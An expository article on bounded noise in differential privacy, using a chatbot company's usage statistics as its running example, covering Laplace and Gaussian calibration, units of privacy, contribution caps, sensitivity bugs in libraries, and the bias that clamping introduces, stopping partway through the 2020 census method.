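# Bounded noise in differential privacy and the privacy accounting of published AI statistics

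## What a noisy statistic promises, and four ways to bound it

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic would come out much the same whether or not any one person's data had gone into it. To provide it, a publisher adds enough random noise to each figure before release. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the method in 2006, and Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) is a book-length introduction to it.

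The noise sometimes turns a small count negative or produces an implausible figure, so publishers bound it. Some limit the noise itself, and others adjust the result afterwards. These choices affect the privacy guarantee differently, which is easy to miss because papers use the same few words for all of them.

Take a company that runs a chatbot and wants to publish how many of its users asked about debt last month. Each user counts once, however many such chats they had, so one user can change the figure by at most 1. Suppose the company publishes the exact count, 412. Then one user deletes their account, and the company reissues the figure for the same month without that user's data: 411. Anyone who knows who left now knows that this person asked about debt. (Had the figure stayed at 412, they would know the opposite.)

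Dwork and Roth call this a differencing attack. In their example, the two questions are how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Large counts give no protection, because the subtraction works as well on four million as on 412.

Rounding doesn't fix it either, because one person can still change the published figure. If the company rounds to the nearest ten, 414 becomes 410 but 415 becomes 420. Dwork and Roth point out that any fixed rule that publishes something informative must give different outputs for at least one pair of datasets that differ in one person's data. An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to those two datasets can tell from the output which one is real. A guarantee that holds whatever the attacker already knows therefore needs randomness.

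### The definitions

A mechanism M is a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. The exact statistic is f, and D and D′ are two datasets.

*Neighbouring datasets* are the pairs that the guarantee compares:

D ~ D′ when D and D′ differ in exactly one privacy unit.

The privacy unit is the person or thing whose data the guarantee covers, here one user. *Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy* (Geng, Ding and colleagues, 2018) uses the common convention of comparing a dataset with the same dataset plus one element. Some other authors replace one record instead. For a single count the choice makes no difference, because either change moves the count by at most 1.

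*Sensitivity* is the most that the statistic can change between neighbours:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all neighbouring D and D′.

For the debt count Δ is 1. It would be larger if the company counted chats, since one user could then add forty.

*Pure differential privacy* with parameter ε (epsilon) is the condition

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], for every set of results S and every neighbouring pair.

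One user's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε is 1, that factor is 2.72. An attacker who knows everyone else's data and starts out 50% sure that this user is in the count will end up between 27% and 73% sure. An attacker who starts at 1% can't get above 3%.

*Approximate differential privacy* adds a second parameter, δ (delta):

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

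Delta is the small amount of probability by which a mechanism may exceed the epsilon limit. How safe a given delta is depends on how many people are in the data, and Dwork and Roth call values around one over the size of the database "very dangerous". For example, a publisher who released each user's complete record with probability one in a million would satisfy the definition with epsilon 0 and delta one in a million, but on a service with 100 million users each release would expose about a hundred people. The standard kinds of noise fail far less severely, but the definition alone does not rule this scheme out.

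*Privacy loss* measures what one particular result o gives away:

L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

For continuous noise, probability densities replace probabilities. The loss is positive when the result was more likely under D and negative when it was more likely under D′. Pure differential privacy requires the loss to always stay between −ε and ε.

None of this protects a person from what others can learn from the statistics about people in general. If a noisy table showed that most users in some small profession ask about debt, an employer might draw conclusions about a member of that profession. Dwork and Roth don't count this as a privacy violation, because the probability of getting the same table would have been nearly the same if that person had never used the service. Their example is a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a study links smoking to cancer.

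### Laplace noise

The standard way to get the pure guarantee is to draw noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric spike around zero whose density, e^(−|x|/b)/(2b), falls off exponentially on both sides. The number b is its scale. The Laplace mechanism publishes

M(D) = f(D) + Lap(Δ/ε),

that is, the true value plus a Laplace draw of scale Δ/ε. The proof takes two lines. Write p(z) and p′(z) for the densities of a result z under D and D′:

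p(z)/p′(z) = exp( ε·(|z − f(D′)| − |z − f(D)|) / Δ )

≤ exp( ε·|f(D) − f(D′)| / Δ ) ≤ e^ε.

The middle step is the triangle inequality, and the last one holds because the two true values never differ by more than Δ.

For the debt count the scale is 1/1 = 1. A Laplace draw lands more than t scales from zero with probability e^(−t), so 95% of draws lie within ln 20 ≈ 3.0 of zero, and the average error is 1. A true count of 412 comes out between 409 and 415 95% of the time. The size of the error doesn't depend on the number of users, which is why counts suit differential privacy well. An error of 3 matters little for a count of 412 but a good deal for a count of 3.

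### Gaussian noise

The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ instead. It can't meet the pure guarantee, because the ratio of two shifted normal densities grows without limit far out in the tails, so it needs a delta above zero. The classical formula, which Dwork and Roth prove for epsilon below 1, is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

At epsilon 1 and delta one in a million this comes to 5.3. (Epsilon 1 sits just outside the range of the proof, but the formula is still safe there.)

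The formula also wastes noise. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found the exact condition. Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. No neat expression gives σ, but a computer finds it by a simple search. For the debt count the answer is about 4.2, which puts 95% of draws within ±8.3. The variance drops by 36% against the classical formula, in line with the saving of at least a third that Balle and Wang report. Put the other way round, a publisher who sticks with 5.3 is really getting a delta of about three in a billion, some three hundred times stricter than intended.

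Part of the waste comes from a crude approximation to the tail of the normal curve. The rest comes from a misreading of delta that is still common. Dwork and Roth gloss approximate differential privacy as a guarantee that the privacy loss stays within epsilon with probability at least 1 − δ. Balle and Wang show that this is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The exact requirement, for every neighbouring pair, is

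Pr[L ≥ ε] − e^ε · Pr[L′ ≤ −ε] ≤ δ,

where L is the loss when the data are D, and L′ is the loss, with the roles of the two datasets swapped, when the data are D′. In the running example with σ at 4.2, the loss exceeds 1 in about 20 releases per million, twenty times more often than delta would suggest on the gloss. The second term takes back about 19 of those 20, because nearly all of these results could also have come from the neighbouring dataset, if somewhat less often. What remains is delta.

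When epsilon is large, the classical formula errs in the opposite direction and gives too little noise. Balle and Wang prove that, for any delta of practical interest, σ can't fall below Δ/√(2ε), but the classical σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε. At a delta of one in a million, the classical σ is certainly too small once epsilon passes about 56. Software tends to enforce the original proof's limit on epsilon. An R package that Giddens documents in *Differentially Private Statistical Analysis and Machine Learning* accepts only epsilon below 1 for the classical version but doesn't restrict it this way for Balle and Wang's.

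So for one count, Gaussian noise gives a weaker guarantee than Laplace noise and has nearly three times the spread. Its thin tails don't help here, because Laplace noise is the likelier source of a large error only beyond about ±33, which either kind of noise almost never reaches. *The magic of Gaussian noise*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, points out that about 849 of a million Laplace draws land more than five standard deviations from zero, while a million Gaussian draws will probably all stay within five. But for this count, the Laplace noise has a much smaller standard deviation.

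People use Gaussian noise anyway because one person usually affects more than one figure. The post gives the example of a table counting how many patients saw each of 50 kinds of specialist, in which one patient might appear in every row. Laplace noise has to grow with the sum of the changes one person can cause, which is 50, so at epsilon 1 each row needs a scale of 50, or a standard deviation of about 71. Gaussian noise has to grow only with the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the change, which is √50, or about 7.1. At the same epsilon and a delta of one in 100,000, it needs a standard deviation of 26 per row. With those settings, the post puts the crossover from Laplace to Gaussian at 8 statistics per person, and the stricter delta of the debt count moves it to 9. A company that publishes thirty chat categories, any of which one user may fall into, is well above that number. Training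 a machine-learning model with differential privacy is further above it, since each data point affects many coordinates at every step.

The advantage of Gaussian noise comes from its lower typical privacy loss. Under Laplace noise with scale 1, every result of 412 or more is exactly e times as likely if the true count is 412 as if it is 411, so when the true count is 412 the loss equals its limit of 1 half the time. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 4.2, the loss is normally distributed with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.24. This loss has no upper limit, but it is typically far below epsilon, and over many releases the typical loss matters more than the worst one.

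Balle and Wang's calibration gives the least Gaussian noise that meets a given privacy guarantee, but other distributions can meet it with less noise. For a single statistic, Geng and colleagues do so with a Laplace distribution cut off at a hard limit. Researchers are still looking for better distributions. In *Mind the Gap*, Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann (2026) mix several Gaussians with different centres, aiming at moderate and large values of epsilon. Because counts are whole numbers, a publisher may prefer whole-number noise. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* includes an exact method for sampling whole-number Gaussian noise, and the Laplace distribution also has a discrete version.

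### Two properties of the guarantee

*Post-processing* is any computation on an already private result that doesn't look at the data again, and it leaves the guarantee intact:

if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so is g(M(D)), for any function g that doesn't use D.

The company can round 411.6 to 412, convert counts to percentages of a public total, or draw a chart without further privacy loss. Going back to the true count to decide how to round would add to the loss.

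*Composition* is the way losses add up over several releases from the same data. In its simplest form,

releases with (ε₁, δ₁), …, (εₖ, δₖ) are together (ε₁ + … + εₖ, δ₁ + … + δₖ)-differentially private.

Some growth in the total epsilon is unavoidable, because if the company published the debt count every day with fresh noise, the average of the published figures would approach the exact count. Composition also limits the differencing attack. Two noisy versions of the count, each with epsilon 1, together have epsilon 2. An attacker can still subtract one from the other, but nothing they learn from the pair can shift the odds about the departed user by more than a factor of e², about 7.4. Tighter bounds on the total exist, and they matter once there are dozens of releases.

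### Four operations that go by the name of clipping

Laplace and Gaussian noise are unbounded, so a noisy count can fall below zero. In *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, Holohan, Braghin and colleagues (2018) give the example of a census query for the number of people born on Mars. The true answer is 0, so on average half of the noisy answers are negative. With a true count of 3, the noisy count is negative about 2.5% of the time under Laplace noise of scale 1 and about 24% of the time under Gaussian noise with σ = 4.2.

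Suppose the true debt count in a small country is 3 and the noise is −5, giving a result of −2. The company could clamp the result, publishing 0 because it is the nearest possible count. Clamping is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The company could instead resample, redrawing the noise until the result is valid, but this usually breaks the guarantee if the noise scale stays the same. Truncated noise never exceeds a fixed limit, but it doesn't by itself prevent negative counts. With a limit of 10, −5 is an ordinary draw and the result is still −2. A contribution limit caps what each user adds to the total, which keeps the sensitivity at 1. It is applied before the noise and doesn't prevent negative results.

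People loosely call all four of these clipping, and the more careful names are also ambiguous. "Truncation", for example, has three meanings. Holohan and colleagues use it to mean clamping. Croft, Sack and Shi (2019) use it to mean restricting the Laplace distribution to the valid range and rescaling it, which produces the same distribution as resampling. Geng and colleagues use it to mean putting a hard limit on the noise itself.

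"Bounding" is just as ambiguous. Holohan and colleagues use it for resampling, though their abstract also uses "bounding/capping" for clamping. A reader who applies the definitions in the table below to their "truncation" and "bounding" will misread both. In *A Bounded-Noise Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, "bounded" means that the noise itself has a hard limit.

"Bounded differential privacy" means that neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, with none added or removed. It does not mean that the noise or the published statistic is bounded. As *A glossary of differential privacy terms* notes, this definition lets a publisher release the total number of records with no noise, whatever epsilon is. The histogram function of the package that Giddens documents involves both meanings of "bounded". By default it uses "bounded" sensitivity, which is a choice of neighbours,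 and sets negative counts to zero, which is clamping. The two settings are independent.

| Operation | Where it acts | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution limit | On each user's input, before the total and the noise | Clamping, clipping (*A glossary of differential privacy terms*); input clipping |
| Clamping | On the noisy result, after the noise | Truncation (Holohan and colleagues); rectifying; capping; output clipping |
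| Resampling | On the draw of the noise, repeated until the result is in range | Bounding (Holohan and colleagues); truncating and normalising (Croft and colleagues) |
| Truncated noise | On the noise distribution, whatever the true value | Truncated Laplacian (Geng and colleagues); bounded noise (*A Bounded-Noise Mechanism for Differential Privacy*) |

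## Choosing the unit of privacy and limiting each person's contribution

Before setting a contribution limit, a publisher has to choose users as the privacy unit, because the definition of differential privacy does not specify one. The unit could be a token (a word or part of one), a document, a conversation or everything one user wrote.

The same epsilon gives very different protection depending on the unit. Suppose a user wrote 10,000 tokens last month across 20 conversations, and a release has an epsilon of 0.1. If the unit is the user, the release can shift the odds of any guess about what this person wrote by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.11. If the unit is the conversation, that limit applies to each conversation separately, and the epsilon for all 20 together is 2. If the unit is the token, the epsilon for everything the user wrote is 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection,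 though a four-token phone number typed once still has an epsilon of only 0.4. If the unit is the document, meaning one file or web page, someone whose name appears on fifty pages has a total epsilon of 5.

Draft guidelines for evaluating differential privacy from NIST (2023), the US standards institute, illustrate the problem with a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. With a single sale as the unit (*event-level* privacy), the guarantee hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less. The draft concludes that differential privacy makes no guarantee against an attacker who wants to know whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Strictly, some guarantee remains, but the two cases are at least 172 purchases apart, so at epsilon 0.1 per sale the odds can shift by a factor of about 30 million.

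In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, final version March 2025), NIST recommends starting with the user as the unit of privacy and choosing a weaker unit only after working out which harms it would fail to prevent. For example, event-level privacy for taxi data protects a single trip but not the address a passenger goes home to every night.

### From one conversation to twenty

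The multiplication by 20 comes from a property called *group privacy*. Start with the full dataset D₀ and remove one user's m conversations one at a time, giving D₁, D₂ and so on to Dₘ. Each step is a pair of neighbours, so the definition applies m times in a row:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

≤ … ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[M(Dₘ) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε)) · δ.

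The last bracket has m terms, none larger than e^((m−1)ε). So a mechanism that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one conversation gives a user with m conversations

(m·ε, m·e^((m−1)ε)·δ)-differential privacy.

Suppose the company publishes a statistic with epsilon 0.1 and delta one in a million per conversation. A user with one conversation gets exactly that guarantee. Ignoring delta, an attacker who is 50% sure that this user discussed debt can end up at most 52.5% sure. For a user with 20 conversations, epsilon rises to 2 and delta grows by a factor of 20 · e^1.9, or about 134, to roughly 13 in 100,000. The same attacker can then end up to 88% sure.

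The formula gives a worst case over all mechanisms, and *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that such conversions are generally loose. If the noise is known to be Gaussian, the publisher can calculate a tighter guarantee. Twenty conversations can move the true value up to 20 times as far as one. Using that distance in Balle and Wang's exact condition gives a delta of about 5 in 100,000 at epsilon 2, which is still about fifty times the advertised delta.

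A user-level guarantee also covers each of the user's conversations with the same epsilon, since removing one conversation is a smaller change than removing them all. Ding, Chen and Dong (2026) point out in *Hybrid-PDP* that this may not be enough when publishers assign different epsilons to different people and records. A bank might promise a customer epsilon 1 overall but epsilon 0.1 for a large cash deposit, and a mechanism that meets the first guarantee can violate the second. The paper's method meets both, in part by deleting a user's records until the remaining records' epsilons add up to no more than the user's.

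Some publishers choose a unit in between, such as one user's activity on one day. NIST warns that limits which reset each day don't protect anything a person does every day. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes another compromise, which protects single actions but sets the epsilon per action so that 99% of users get a stated user-level guarantee. The most active 1% get a weaker one. Adding inactive users to the data weakens everyone else's protection, because it lowers the number of actions that covers 99% of users and so raises the epsilon per action.

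### Adding, removing or replacing a unit

After choosing the unit, the publisher must also choose between add-or-remove and replacement neighbours. A single count has the same sensitivity under both, but the sensitivity of a sum can differ. For values between L and U, it is the larger of |L| and |U| under add-or-remove, and U − L under replacement. A sum of ages between 18 and 100 has sensitivity 100 under add-or-remove and 82 under replacement.

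Replacement sometimes requires more noise. If each user falls into exactly one of thirty categories, removing a user changes one count by 1, but replacing a user can lower one count and raise another, which doubles the Laplace noise. In general, a replacement is one removal followed by one addition, so by the group formula an add-or-remove guarantee with epsilon 1 is a replacement guarantee with epsilon 2 at worst. A replacement guarantee does not imply an add-or-remove guarantee, because replacement neighbours always have the same size and the mechanism may reveal the exact size of the dataset.

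### Capping what each user adds

The debt count needs no cap beyond counting each user once. Now suppose the company wants to publish how many messages about debt its users sent. One user could have sent any number, so the sensitivity has no limit and no finite amount of noise is enough. The company has to create a limit:

1. It caps the number of records per user, say at 10 conversations, keeping either the first 10 or a random 10.
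2. It caps the value of each record, say at 50 messages, so that a conversation with 300 messages counts as 50.
3. It multiplies the two. One user can now change the total by at most 500, so the sensitivity is 500, and at epsilon 1 the Laplace noise has scale 500.

Capping each user's total directly has the same effect with less waste. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, adds up everything a user contributes across all topics and, if the sum exceeds a fixed bound, shrinks all of it in proportion. For a table with many categories, capping the number of categories per user also helps. A user limited to 10 messages in each of 4 categories can change the table by 40 in total, which sets the scale of Laplace noise, but only by 20 in straight-line distance, which sets the scale of Gaussian noise. In model training, gradient clipping applies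 the same idea to each example's influence on the model.

Each of these caps limits contributions and so lowers the sensitivity, whereas clamping, resampling and truncated noise leave it unchanged. The noise scale is proportional to the sensitivity, so halving the cap on a user's total halves the noise. Caps introduce bias, because messages above the cap are left out of the total, and averaging does not remove it.

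Usage data make this price steep. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, note that real data usually have long tails, with a maximum that may be orders of magnitude above the median. Say that 1,000 users discussed debt. Of these, 900 sent 2 messages each, 90 sent 20, nine sent 100, and one, probably a script, sent 10,000. The true total is 14,500. With Laplace noise at epsilon 1, three possible caps on a user's total give the following:

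| Cap per user | Total after the cap | Messages lost to the cap | 95% of noise draws fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,300 | 12,200 | ±15 |
| 100 | 4,600 | 9,900 | ±300 |
| 10,000 | 14,500 | 0 | ±30,000 |

The lowest cap gives a precise figure but leaves out about half of ordinary users' messages. The highest cap introduces no bias, but the published total would be negative about 12% of the time.

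Raising the cap by one message recovers one message from every user above it and adds 1/ε to the average size of the noise. At epsilon 1, raising the cap therefore reduces the sum of lost messages and average noise as long as more than one user is above it. At a cap of 100, only the script is still above it, so each further increase recovers one message and adds one to the average noise. The sum is 10,000 at a cap of 100 and also at a cap of 10,000. With ten times as many users in the same proportions, ten would be above 100, and a higher cap would give a smaller sum.

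The two caps tie by that measure, but I doubt anyone would publish the count from the second. The company can label the first count "messages about debt, counting at most 100 per user", and under that description it is accurate to within 300. But the company can't also publish the exact bias, because all 9,900 missing messages belong to one user and the number would expose that person.

### Who counts as one user

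To enforce a cap, the publisher has to know which records belong to the same person. Amin and colleagues observe that this is in tension with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, since the publisher must keep records attached to identifiers it could otherwise delete. One person can also have several identifiers. Someone with two accounts has two caps and, by the group formula, twice the epsilon. If a system treats each session as a person, people who open a fresh private browser session for embarrassing questions get the least protection, although they care most about it.

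Shared records complicate the cap further, because a group chat counts towards the cap of everyone in it. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) treats this as an optimisation problem, keeping as many records as possible while no user appears in more than b of them. Enforcing the cap on a live stream of data also takes memory. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) gives the intuition that tracking k users who have reached the cap takes at least on the order of k bits.

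### Choosing the cap without giving anything away

A cap of 100 looks best in the table above, but choosing it for that reason means using the data. According to Amin and colleagues, if the cap comes from the data by any route that isn't differentially private, including an analyst's own experience of exploring the data, the formal guarantee no longer holds for anything downstream.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that shows how a cap computed exactly from the data can reveal information about one person. Suppose a system caps the number of groups each person may appear in at the exact 83rd percentile of the data. The attacker wants to know whether Alice appears only in the group "normal" or in "embarrassing" as well. They mix Alice's data with 99 made-up inputs, 82 that appear in one group and 17 that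 appear in both. When the inputs are sorted by number of groups, Alice is 83rd out of 100 in either case, so the cap equals the number of groups she appears in. If the system publishes the cap, the attacker learns the answer directly. If it doesn't, the noise is twice as large when Alice appears in both groups, and an attacker who knows the other 99 inputs can subtract them and judge from the size of the noise which case is true.

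A publisher can avoid the problem by fixing the cap in advance, as NIST's draft tells analysts to do. Public data can help in choosing the cap. Cao, Bi and Zhang (2026), in *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments*, use public statistics to rescale the private data, after which a suitable cap depends only on the numbers of records and variables.

Otherwise the publisher has to use some of the privacy budget to choose the cap. The company could use epsilon 0.1 for a noisy estimate of a high percentile and 0.9 for the total. At a cap of 100, that raises the noise scale from 100 to 111, which is worth it to avoid a bad cap. Cheu and colleagues, whose system runs at Google, split the data instead of epsilon. They use a random sample of uploads to privately estimate the cap and the rest to compute the statistic. Since no upload is used for both, the overall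 epsilon and delta stay the same.

Their default is the 83rd percentile, which they chose because it needs the smallest sample to estimate, not because it minimises the error of the result. It would be a poor choice for the skewed messages above, where the 83rd percentile is 2 messages and the capped total would be 2,000. It works better for quantities that vary less between people. Their system treats each upload from a device as the unit of privacy, and they plan to add units such as one user's week later. In Google's separate study of chatbot conversations, the unit is one conversation rather than one user.

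### When software gets the sensitivity wrong

All of this assumes that the computer adds correctly. While writing proofs for the open-source library OpenDP, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (*Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, 2022) found that essentially every library for differential privacy added too little noise to sums. The libraries used the textbook sensitivity, which can be too low because computer arithmetic isn't exact.

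The simplest failure is overflow. A signed 32-bit integer can't go above 2,147,483,647, and in most software adding 1 to that number gives −2,147,483,648, so one extra record can change the total by over four billion. A count of 412 users is far below the limit, but a popular chatbot's monthly token total could easily exceed it.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because it can make a sum more sensitive than the library assumes. The common 32-bit format for decimal numbers can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. Casacuberta and colleagues build a dataset of about 16.8 million ones and 8.4 million twos. Its sum is 33,554,432 if the ones are added first, but only 16,777,216 if the twos are, because adding the ones then leaves the total unchanged. Differential privacy treats both orderings as the same dataset, and the library assumes a sensitivity of 2. The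 problem also affects more precise 64-bit numbers in larger datasets. With about a billion records, adding one more can change the sum by 33 times the assumed sensitivity, which turns a stated epsilon of 1 into 33.

The attacks worked on libraries from Google and IBM, among others. In all but 3 of 20,000 runs of one experiment, the attack correctly guessed which of two neighbouring datasets had produced the result. If the claimed epsilon of 0.5 had been true, no attack could be expected to guess correctly more than 62% of the time. The datasets were contrived, and the danger is greatest where outsiders can send their own queries to a live system. A company that publishes one table a month faces less risk, but its stated epsilon would still be false.

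Several libraries have changed their code in response. The remedies include limiting the number of records, adding positive and negative numbers separately, and converting decimals to whole numbers before summing.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), an audit of widely used open-source libraries, found another mistake of this kind in the covariance function of the SmartNoise toolkit. The code calculated sensitivity as if extreme values had been capped, but it never capped them, so a single outlier could change the result by any amount. The auditors found the mistake by running the function on neighbouring datasets and comparing the change in the result with the declared sensitivity.

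## Clamping the noisy result to a valid range

Even with the right sensitivity, adding noise can produce an impossible figure, like the small country's debt count of −2. Clamping moves such a result to the nearest end of a range from L to U:

clamp(z) = min(max(z, L), U).

For a count, L is 0. U can be infinite or any number the company fixes without looking at its data, such as the country's published population.

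### Why clamping leaves the guarantee unchanged

Take any set S of results that the company might publish, and let T be the set of noisy values that clamping turns into a member of S. If S contains only 0, for example, T contains 0 and every negative number. The published figure lands in S exactly when the noisy figure lands in T, so for neighbouring datasets D and D′

Pr[clamp(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T]

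≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[clamp(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

The second line applies the definition of differential privacy to T. T must be the same set for both datasets, which it is as long as L and U don't depend on the data. The argument uses nothing else about clamping or the noise, so it proves the post-processing property for any fixed computation on a noisy result. If the computation is random, the inequality holds for each outcome of that randomness and therefore on average.

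Clamping doesn't strengthen the guarantee either. With Laplace noise and a clamp at 0,

Pr[the company publishes 0 | true count 0] = 1/2,

Pr[the company publishes 0 | true count 1] = (1/2) · e^(−ε).

The ratio is e^ε, the most that the guarantee allows. At epsilon 1 the two probabilities are 50% and 18%. Every negative result was already e^ε times as likely under a count of 0 as under a count of 1, and merging results that share a ratio leaves the ratio alone. An attacker trying to tell these two counts apart learns as much from a 0 as from a −2. A publisher who clamps therefore can't get away with less noise. (With Gaussian noise, merging the negative results does lower the loss for counts near 0, but the guarantee must also cover 411 and 412, where clamping almost never happens.)

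### What clamping does to averages and totals

Clamping makes a single figure more accurate, because the true count lies inside the range and moving an outside result to the nearest edge always brings it closer. For a true count of 0 and Laplace noise of scale 1, clamping negative results to 0 halves the mean squared error, from 2 to 1.

The trouble starts when someone adds up or averages clamped figures. Positive and negative errors normally cancel, but clamping removes negative errors and leaves the positive ones. McGlinchey and Mason (2021), in *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy*, give the average result for a true count q and Laplace scale b:

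mean after clamping = q + (b/2) · e^(−q/b).

The added term is the bias. The noisy count is negative with probability (1/2)·e^(−q/b), and clamping a negative count to zero raises it by b on average. At scale b = 1, the bias is 0.5 for a true count of 0, 0.18 for a count of 1, 0.02 for a count of 3 and negligible for a count of 412.

Suppose the company sorts each user in the small country into one of 1,020 topics. The country has 412 users, about 20 in each of 20 topics, and the other 1,000 topics are empty. The noisy counts add up to 412 on average, and their sum is within 89 of that 95% of the time. After clamping, the 1,000 empty topics contribute about 0.5 each, so the table adds up to about 912, which is about 500 more than the number of users. The clamped sum is more precise, varying by only about ±55, but it is centered on the wrong total.

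If the company also publishes the total with its own noise of scale 1, that total will be about 412, but the table will add up to 912. Anyone who calculates shares from the table will find that a topic with 20 users has 2% of the country instead of 5%. The bias grows in proportion to the noise, so at epsilon 0.1 the empty topics would add about 5,000 people.

Under pure differential privacy, no procedure that publishes only non-negative numbers can be unbiased for every count. Suppose such a procedure is right on average for an empty topic. Non-negative numbers average 0 only if all of them are 0, so it always publishes 0 for an empty topic. Under pure differential privacy, a result that never occurs for a count of 0 can't occur for a count of 1 either. Repeating this step rules it out for every larger count, so the procedure publishes 0 for every topic. McGlinchey and Mason prove a version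 of this for every way of post-processing Laplace noise into non-negative results. They also show that subtracting a constant before clamping can lower the worst-case bias. For noise of scale 1, the best constant is about 0.35, which cuts the worst bias from 0.5 to 0.35 but makes large counts 0.35 too low on average.

Clamping a noisy result at both ends of a range creates bias at each end. *Statistical Properties of Sanitized Results from Differentially Private Laplace Mechanism* (Liu, 2016) shows that a clamped result is right on average only if the true value lies exactly halfway between the ends. For example, if the company publishes the share of a country's 100 users who asked about debt, clamped between 0% and 100% at epsilon 0.1, the published figure averages about 6% when the true share is 2% and about 94% when it is 98%.

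### Results at the ends of the range

Clamping also moves all the probability outside the range to its endpoints, so a published 0 doesn't mean that a category is empty. At epsilon 0.1, a category with 3 users comes out as exactly 0 about 37% of the time. As the noise grows, the probabilities that a clamped share is 0% or 100% each approach one half.

Values at the end of a range often break later calculations. A growth rate computed from a clamped 0 divides by zero, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Holohan and colleagues give the example of a variance, where 0 would mean that everyone in the data had the same value. In such cases they prefer resampling, which never returns exactly the boundary value.

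### Liu's simulations

Liu compared clamping with resampling in two simulations. One used the variances of two variables and their covariance, with a true correlation of 0, −0.4 or 0.7. Liu split a total epsilon of 1 equally among the three statistics, varied the sample size from 50 to 800, and drew the noise 500 times for each setting. In small samples, both procedures gave clearly biased results except when the true correlation was 0, the middle of its range. Resampling was more biased than clamping. Both biases shrank towards zero as the sample grew, because one person affects a variance less in a larger sample, so less noise is added.

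Liu used the same noise scale for clamping and resampling. This favors resampling, which usually needs more noise to give the same privacy guarantee. When McGlinchey and Mason doubled the noise scale for resampling to match clamping's guarantee for non-negative results, resampling had more than twice the bias of clamping at every true value.

The other simulation resembles a usage table more closely. Liu drew samples of 50 to 500 people from a population split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% among four groups, added noise at epsilon 0.1, 0.5 or 1, bounded each share between 0 and 1, and adjusted the four shares to add up to 1. Liu ran each setting 500 times. When the adjustment was a simple rescaling, bias was minimal at epsilon 0.5 and 1. At epsilon 0.1 in small samples, the 10% group's share was too large and the 40% group's share was too small.

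Liu also calculated 95% confidence intervals from the noisy shares and counted how often they contained the true population share. They did so about 95% of the time at epsilon 1, 85% to 92% at epsilon 0.5 for samples of up to 300, and 50% to 80% at epsilon 0.1 for all sample sizes. Clamping did worse than resampling in small samples at epsilon 0.1.

Bounding causes only part of this failure. The intervals allowed for sampling error but not for the added noise, and that omission alone can cause much of the failure. At epsilon 0.1 and 500 people, an ordinary interval for a share of 40% would contain the truth only about 80% of the time even without bounding. As a partial remedy, Liu released five noisy versions, each with a fifth of epsilon, and estimated the extra uncertainty from the differences between them. The intervals then covered the truth much more often, but each version was noisier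 and the bias from bounding grew.

The usual margin of error still holds for a single clamped count. At epsilon 1, the published count ±3 contains the true count at least 95% of the time, because clamping never moves a result away from the truth. The margin can fail for sums. In the table of 1,020 topics, a reader who knows the noise scale would calculate a total of 912 ± 89, which is far from the true total of 412.

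### Forcing census counts to be non-negative

The US Census Bureau faced this problem on a far larger scale when it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The Bureau added whole-number Gaussian noise to counts at every geographic level, from the nation down to the census block. It then converted the noisy counts into a file with one record per person, the only format its tabulation software accepts. A file cannot contain a negative number of records, so every count had to become a non-negative whole number.

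The tables for redrawing voting districts divide people into 2,016 combinations of housing type, voting age, Hispanic origin and race, for each of 5.9 million blocks. That makes 11.9 billion cells for about 331 million people, so at least 97% of the cells are empty. Even with Laplace noise of only scale 1, clamping each cell separately at zero would have added almost six billion people to the total.

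The Bureau instead adjusted the counts together. The program started with the whole country. It found the non-negative counts closest to the noisy ones, giving more weight to counts with less noise, and rounded them to whole numbers. It then did the same for the states, requiring the state counts to add up to the national counts, and continued down to the blocks.

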